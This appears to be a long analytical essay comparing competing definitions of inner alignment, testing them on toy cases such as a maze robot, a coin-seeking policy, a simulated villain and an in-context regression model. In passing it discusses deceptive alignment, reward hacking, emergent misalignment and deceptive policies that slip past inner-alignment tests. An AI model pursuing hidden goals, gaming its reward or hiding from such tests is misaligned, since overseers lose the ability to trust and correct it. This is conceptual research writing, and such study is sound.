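The original definition is still used in teaching. *Week 3*, a session in an MIT course on AI safety, treats inner alignment as the question of whether a model's goals match the objective it was trained on, "even when that objective is correct". It covers mesa-optimisation, goal misgeneralisation and deceptive alignment. Its core readings include Anthropic's 2025 study, although the objective in that study was incorrect because it rewarded cheating. The session evidently includes cases where a bad reward leads to goals that nobody rewarded, which its definition doesn't clearly cover.

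Byrnes kept his definition of inner alignment when he revised his account in January 2026. He warns readers that this definition differs from the 2019 one, and he still separates inner from outer alignment only when the reward depends solely on behaviour.

Researchers who experiment on language models tend to report more specific quantities. Golechha and colleagues give separate rates for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, as do Yudelson and Ivanov, who also test for reward-seeking. Dubiński and colleagues distinguish misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that needs a cue. Researchers can measure each of these without deciding what the training objective would have rewarded in situations that never came up, a question Shah's two stories left open.

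## Candidate definitions tested on the same cases

Anyone who wants one definition of inner alignment for both fixed-objective search and optimisation under uncertainty has to decide what it should achieve. Four requirements seem reasonable:

1. It applies in both settings.
2. It gives one verdict per case, so that two people who know all the facts agree on whether a failure is inner.
3. It gives the same verdict when somebody rewrites the same problem in different notation.
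4. It picks out something that outer alignment leaves unsolved.

Not everyone needs all four. Shah found the terms more useful for structuring a plan than for sorting failures, and so presumably doesn't need exactly one verdict per case.

### Five candidates and four cases

Researchers have proposed or implied at least five definitions of an inner alignment failure:

- A mesa-objective gap. The model runs a search, and the objective of that search differs from the base objective, as in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.
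- An exploited search. Something the base optimiser has selected takes advantage of flaws in the search, as Wentworth proposed.
- A harmful prior. The learning method fills in missing information in a way that favours a harmful candidate. Demski and Hubinger had this in mind in 2021.
- A behavioural departure. The system competently pursues something other than the base objective, whatever happens inside it.
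- Poor behaviour by the reward. In the comments on *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, Hubinger offered a looser definition, under which a model is inner aligned if it shows "good behavior according to the reward function".

The table applies the candidate definitions to four cases. Policy G fails only when the arrow moves, and policy C always loses 20 points. The third case is the model's accurate prediction of the villain Dr Nefarious's letter. The fourth is the in-context regression model, which fits a line to (1, 1) and (2, 4) when the intended rule is squaring.

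| Candidate | Policy G | Policy C | Dr Nefarious | In-context regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-objective gap | Inner if G searches | Inner if C searches | Disputed, probably not inner | Disputed, depends on what counts as search |
| Exploited search | Not inner | Disputed, inner if C obstructs the search | Not inner | Not inner |
| Harmful prior | Inner | Disputed, inner if the bias includes the search | Disputed, not inner for the letter | Disputed, since the inner learner's prior is at fault |
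| Behavioural departure | Inner | Disputed, inner if training mazes count | Not inner | Disputed, probably a lack of capability |
| Poor behaviour by the reward | Inner | Disputed, depends on the pass mark | Not inner | Inner |

G is the clearest case, although the 2019 definition does not apply to a robot that steers towards green by reflex, because such a robot has no mesa-objective. G counts as free of inner alignment failure only under Wentworth's candidate definition.

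C is disputed in four rows. By the standard Wentworth applied to masturbation, C is an inner failure. But he also concluded that inner failures have to exploit the search, and by that standard C counts only if it kept the training algorithm from finding faster routes. A learner that keeps only policies with perfect training scores would drop C, whatever the learner's prior. However, Demski combines prior and search into "inductive bias", and a search that makes only small changes is biased towards C. C visibly pursues coins, which the base objective does not reward, but this isn't goal misgeneralisation because C also pursues them in training.

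Hubinger's looser version doesn't specify how well a model has to behave. C passes if the pass mark is 75 and fails if it is 90. If the arrow moves in 10% of mazes, G's expected score is 90. A pass mark of 85 would then pass G and fail C, which is the opposite of what most people who worry about inner alignment would want.

Demski thinks the Dr Nefarious case could also be an inner failure. One could argue that it has a mesa-objective gap, because the model simulates the villain's planning, and that planning determines the words the model outputs. But the 2019 definition concerns the whole network, which does exactly what its base objective rewards. A better prior would only make the network's prediction of the letter more accurate. A harmful prior is easier to find in the version where the villain makes a deal with a subagent.

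The regression model errs because the learner inside the network has a prior that answers lie on a line through zero. If every training prompt contained points on such lines, this prior would have improved performance in training, which would help explain why the base optimiser selected this network.

Whether the error is a behavioural departure depends on whether the model is competent. Retuning the step size $\eta$ of a one-step model doesn't teach it to square. With $\eta=2/3$, the step gives

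$$\hat w=\frac{2/3}{2}\,(1\times 1+4\times 2)=3,$$

so the model correctly answers 9 for an input of 3, but it answers 12 for an input of 4, where the right answer is 16. This looks like an inability to fit curves. Someone could still say that the model competently pursues the goal of fitting lines, but that description makes no difference to any prediction.

Under Hubinger's looser version, this wrong sum is an inner alignment failure. Ngo objected that the definition would include every capability and robustness problem, and so would not really be about alignment. Hubinger thought a definition could exclude capability failures without requiring a mesa-optimiser, but that this was much trickier. That difficulty was a major reason for the restrictive definition in the 2019 paper. Wentworth asked why anyone would need a name for inner alignment once it no longer involved inner optimisers.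 He expected the name to mislead people into treating inner optimisers as the main problem.

### One policy, three objectives

Suppose designers train the robot in a thousand mazes, each with the arrow at the exit, and training produces G. They can describe what they wanted in three ways.

| Objective | G's score | Best possible score | Verdict on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the training mazes | 100 | 100 | Outer failure by Wentworth's first definition |
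| Reach the exit in every maze | 100 or 0 | 100 | Inner failure by Hubinger's definition |
| Expected score with a 10% chance of a moved arrow | 90 | 100 | Failure of search |

The robot makes the same turns under all three descriptions of the objective, but the fault differs. If the objective is the training score alone, G is optimal, so a perfect search could return it and the objective must be at fault. If the objective is to reach the exit in every maze, the objective is good and G pursues the wrong goal. If the objective includes the 10% chance, E, which seeks the exit, scores higher than G, so an optimiser that returns G has missed a better candidate.

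The last description adds information if the designers really move the arrow in a hundred of the thousand training mazes. The optimiser then receives evidence against G, so returning G anyway is a different kind of mistake and the verdict should change. But if the designers only write the formula in a notebook and train on the original mazes, the training run is unchanged, yet Wentworth's first definition gives a different verdict. The requirement should therefore allow a verdict to depend on what the base optimiser could learn and on which situations the designers care about, but not on where somebody writes these things down.

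A harmful prior can disappear in a similar way. Suppose the learner breaks ties in favour of shorter descriptions, and E takes 12 bits and G takes 10. An engineer could get the same choice between them by subtracting the description length from the training score. E then scores $100-12=88$ and G scores $100-10=90$, so a perfect search returns G. This change of notation moves the fault from the prior to the objective. The example is realistic, because engineers do add complexity penalties to their objectives. The candidate definition works only if everybody agrees to count such a penalty as part of the prior wherever it appears.

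The ambiguity in the maze table affects all three candidates that compare a model with the base objective or the reward. Going to green things never conflicts with the average training score, but it conflicts with the goal of reaching the exit in every maze. Hubinger's solution was to define the objective over all data, including deployment data. Once designers fix the reward rule and the set of mazes in this way, the verdict on G's behaviour no longer depends on the notation. They still have to decide what the rule implies in unfamiliar mazes and how much weight to give each maze.

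Wentworth's candidate definition also passes if it requires exploitation, since G did nothing to obstruct the search in any of the descriptions. But under that definition, there is never an inner failure in the case that many researchers wanted the term to cover.

Suppose an engineer rewrites a route-planning version of G as an enormous table that gives the same turn as the planner for every sequence of camera images. The mesa-objective gap disappears, although the robot will still walk into the same dead ends. The difference between the planner and the table may matter for predicting what further training will do, but it doesn't affect the harm this fixed robot can do.

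Fixed-objective search is also a problem for several of the definitions. When the score is complete, tied candidates are equally good for the designers, so a prior that breaks ties cannot do any harm. A behavioural departure, or behaviour that is poor according to the reward, can only be a low score, so the definitions based on these only measure how well the search worked. Read literally, the definition based on a mesa-objective gap can apply even to a candidate with the best possible score. A planner that seeks green and succeeds in every maze on a complete list would count as inner misaligned, although there would be no other maze in which it could fail.

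Which failures are left for inner alignment to cover depends on how much outer alignment includes. If outer alignment includes the data and the prior, as Wentworth wanted, the only failure left is an exploited search. Under Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, all five candidate definitions of inner alignment cover some failures, but the one that defines inner misalignment as a mesa-objective gap covers too few. A reflexive G could follow a good objective into a dead end, and this would count as neither an outer nor an inner alignment failure.

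### Imperfect search as uncertainty

Demski's most direct attempt at unification treats imperfect search as logical uncertainty. Suppose a search stops after trying C, which scores 80, and a dozen variants that score about 70. It has in effect misestimated the score of E, which it could have calculated. A learner that returns G wrongly predicts where the arrow will be. On this view, "the uncertainty is messed up" in every inner problem.

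This definition meets the requirement to cover both settings better than any of the five candidates. It gives G and C the same verdict and also covers exploitation. If C avoids the corridors where a faster exit would show up in the data, the learner is relying on a biased sample. Moving the 10% from the prior into the score doesn't change the verdict. Neither does the length penalty, if engineers added it as a guess about which policies will work in new mazes.

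However, gradient descent doesn't explicitly assign probabilities to networks it hasn't tried, so describing its shortfalls as mistaken beliefs is an interpretation. The proposal also requires a way to separate uncertainty from what the goal refers to. Nobody has formalised that separation, so a change in notation can still move a fault from one category to the other.

The proposal is also too broad, because a route planner that misjudges tomorrow's traffic also handles uncertainty badly. Demski recognised this and wanted to keep a special subset of inner alignment for mesa-optimisers, but defining that subset is the original problem again. The proposal therefore leaves a problem for inner alignment to solve, but does not yet identify which part of that problem is about alignment.

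### Making inner and outer a pair

In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), Demski was more concerned with how the definitions fit together. Hubinger had defined intent alignment by a system's behavioural objective. Demski thought this came too close to defining it by the system's actual effects, and proposed using the mesa-objective instead. Outer and inner alignment would then directly imply intent alignment, and he thought this arrangement would be much easier to explain to beginners. He would replace capability robustness with "inner robustness", meaning that the system's ways of achieving its mesa-objective keep working in new situations.

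The change makes inner alignment the natural complement of outer alignment, which helps with the requirement that it leave something to solve. But it also makes the scheme depend even more on there being a mesa-objective. One reply said that neither its author nor Shah expected mesa-optimisers to appear in practice, and asked for a notion of intent that includes messy, partly competing goals. Shah did not object to the term "mesa-objective" if it meant "whatever the system is trying to do". He objected that a mesa-objective, as people usually use the term, has to apply to every input, whereas one can limit the requirement of acceptable behaviour to inputs that are reasonably likely to occur.

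Another commenter tried to make the objectives measurable by imagining an experimenter who could place an agent in every environment that physics allows. A theorem supports this approach. If the experimenter can freely change how the environment responds to each action, the agent's choices determine its reward function up to a change of scale and zero point. The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of states and actions and an agent that always acts optimally.

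The commenter first identified this reward function with the mesa-objective, but later swapped the terms and called it the behavioural objective. A person may aim for happiness and still do things that make them unhappy, so a function that fits everything they do may not describe their aim. On the revised account, a mesa-objective applies only to situations in which the system pursues it coherently. In the training mazes, G's behaviour fits both "reach the exit" and "reach the arrow", but once the arrow moves, it fits only "reach the arrow".

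This would help with rewriting, because people would have to specify the situations before comparing objectives. It is less helpful for reaching a single verdict, since the same system may have different objectives in different sets of situations. The only function that fits all its behaviour may be a constant, which would not identify its goal. A critic also doubted that one can put the "same agent" into arbitrary environments, because the boundary between agent and environment is part of our description and not of the world.

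Demski then combined the objective-focused and generalisation-focused approaches in a single diagram. Each route to safety has a part that resembles inner alignment. On one route that part requires a mesa-objective, and on the other it requires only a behavioural objective. A reflexive G therefore gets no verdict on the first route and fails on the second. Demski noticed that by "the inner alignment problem" he meant objective robustness, and he thought it unfortunate that the name belonged to the narrower concept. He considered counting systems without a mesa-objective as inner aligned, but this would include many trivial systems, such as a bottle cap.

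He also revised objective robustness to mean that the behavioural objective "generalizes acceptably". A model that behaves acceptably everywhere and performs well on average in training should satisfy its designers, and acceptable behaviour should be easier to achieve than perfect generalisation. This is a sensible aim, but people may judge the same model differently until somebody decides what counts as acceptable. One designer might accept a dead end that delays the robot by a minute, and another might not.

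In reply, Wentworth proposed a further test, which is whether a division of the problem lets separate teams work on separate components without undoing each other's work. Inner alignment, he argued, should therefore ideally depend only on the architecture, the starting parameters and the training algorithm. He acknowledged that problems like Dr Nefarious would then have to belong to another component. G doesn't fit this division well, because designers could prevent it by changing either the architecture (using a different camera) or the data (adding mazes with moved arrows).

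Demski answered that subproblems can be useful even if their solutions don't fit together. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Its inventor first found systems with one desirable property each, then systems with several. The final method has no separate parts that correspond to those properties. Similarly, a definition could help researchers make progress even if it doesn't divide the alignment problem neatly.

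### Goal-directed models

Adam Shimi proposed replacing the concept of mesa-optimisers with that of learned goal-directed systems. He expected fairly powerful systems could pursue goals without the simple structure of an inner search, and thought researchers should worry about those too. Demski strongly agreed. Another researcher suggested testing solutions against the same intermediate case, in which it makes sense to describe a system as having the wrong goal, but the system need not contain an explicit search, world model or utility function.

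This definition would cover a draught-following robot and a sufficiently flexible G. It would probably exclude the regression model, which has no goal about the world outside its prompt. It would therefore fit the cases people worry about better than a mesa-objective gap does, and it would leave a problem for inner alignment to solve. It would fit fixed-objective search less well, because it would not cover a selfish gene that exploits the search without pursuing anything.

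Getting a single verdict is harder. Demski pointed out that a test for goal-directedness like Shimi's needs a model of the environment, which will always be imperfect. He added that an inner optimiser could exploit the imperfections to look harmless. Shimi accepted that a definition was only a first step. He hoped researchers could use it to filter out strongly goal-directed systems, and to identify which properties of environments matter without modelling every detail.

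### Causes and degrees

Ngo offered several definitions in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). The simplest extends the conventional view he had described to Wentworth, and counts competent, undesirable behaviour that gets a low reward in a new environment as an inner failure, whether or not there is a mesa-optimiser. Ngo noted that this definition becomes unclear when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

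He therefore suggested classifying failures by their causes. A failure is mainly outer if changing a few training rewards would have prevented the behaviour, and mainly inner if the learner's inductive biases were so strong that almost no change in rewards would have helped. This classification doesn't depend on what the reward would have been in an unfamiliar situation, and it allows a failure to be partly outer and partly inner.

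G is hard to classify under this definition. In mazes where the arrow marks the exit, any reward for reaching the exit also rewards G, so improving the reward for the final result doesn't help and the failure is inner. But adding a few mazes with moved arrows might easily prevent the failure, and if adding data counts as changing the rewards, the failure is outer. The same ambiguity applies to the CoinRun agents trained with 2% of coins placed randomly.

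Verdicts also depend on what designers can reward. Most rewards depend only on behaviour, but Ngo mentions speculative proposals to base them on a network's internal activity. If these worked, G might become an outer failure, because the designers could have penalised its internal preference for green. He regards this as an advantage of the definition, since it turns hidden problems into ones that people know how to fix. However, the verdict on the same robot then changes with the available technology.

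For systems that keep learning after deployment, the diagnosis is also a matter of degree. If feedback can correct a bad goal within ten updates, Ngo would mainly blame the rewards, but a goal that survives 100,000 updates suggests a strong bias. He sees no need to fix a boundary between the two cases. His account doesn't give a single verdict for each case, but it helps identify which remedy is likely to work, which seems more useful for some purposes. It applies naturally to training under uncertainty, but is little help with a fixed-objective search that stops too early.

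### Inferring the reward from the situation

Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* gives what he calls an almost formal definition. It starts from a version of meta-reinforcement learning in which the agent does not observe its rewards while it acts. The training algorithm calculates them afterwards, and none are available once training ends. In his simplest example, pulling a lever produces a list of numbers $o$, and the hidden reward is $r=f(o)$ for a fixed function $f$. The agent has to learn an approximation of $f$ to choose well between levers it has never seen. It is inner misaligned if the reward function it implicitly represents doesn't match the desired one on the new task.

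The regression case fits this fairly well. The examples in the prompt define a task, and the network must infer what counts as a good answer. If it infers "stay on the line" when the user wants squares, it is inner misaligned. Leike applies the same idea to language models that misunderstand the goal of a few examples in a prompt and then plan for the wrong goal. G also fits if each maze is a new task and the robot has learned to treat green as a sign of reward.

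The definition compares the agent's reward function with the desired one, not the one used in training. If designers mistakenly reward the robot for touching arrows and it learns this reward perfectly, the robot is inner misaligned by Leike's wording, although most researchers would call the reward an outer failure. Replacing "desired" with "training" would fix this but bring back the question of what the training reward implies in new mazes. The definition also doesn't cover fixed-objective search, where no reward is hidden.

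Leike thinks designers can reduce the inner problem to outer alignment if they have a reward function they trust on the new tasks. They would need to detect when the tasks change, retrain the agent, and keep it from doing anything dangerous in the meantime. The agent's own behaviour can make this harder by changing the tasks. In his example, a game-playing system uses toxic language and drives away some of its users, and the remaining users prefer games it misunderstands. If this programme works, the remaining inner alignment problem is mainly to detect changes and respond in time.

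### Replacing the terms

Some proposals would abandon the distinction. Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that human values are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuitry. If so, eliminating such failures would rule out the only process known to have produced values that people can accept. Another critic argues that proving a model is an optimiser reveals very little about it, because sufficiently clever rules of thumb can also reach any goal. This critic thinks researchers should start from the questions they want to answer.

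A more formal replacement divides the problem into reward specification and adequate policy learning. In reward specification, designers define a function that scores a whole policy, including what it does in rare and unfamiliar situations, so that every nearly optimal policy is desirable. In adequate policy learning, they must find a policy that is nearly optimal by this score. With a 10% chance of a moved arrow, G falls 10 points short and C falls 20 points short, both failures of policy learning. The Dr Nefarious case is a failure of specification, because accurate prediction was the wrong thing to score.

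This definition works in both settings and still applies under most changes of notation. It considers only behaviour, so it treats the planning version of G and the enormous table alike. The proposal's author argues that a test for inner misalignment can't be reliable if it can give different results for two policies with identical behaviour, because training may find a deceptive policy in a form that the test misses. However, "behaviour" has to include side effects such as a row-hammer attack.

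The replacement definition is meant to put incompetence and wrong goals in the same category, because an AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere after forgetting that people need it is as dangerous as one that removes it on purpose. Grouping them leaves a great deal to solve in policy learning, but a designer can't tell from a 10-point shortfall in G whether to change the data, the architecture or the search.

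The scoring function must also include a formal model of the world. For the maze robot, someone would have to estimate how often arrows move before calculating that G is 10 points short. A reader of the proposal thought there would almost certainly be policies that exploit any such scoring function to get a good score while doing harm. The author agreed that this was likely for most functions, and classed it as an outer alignment problem.
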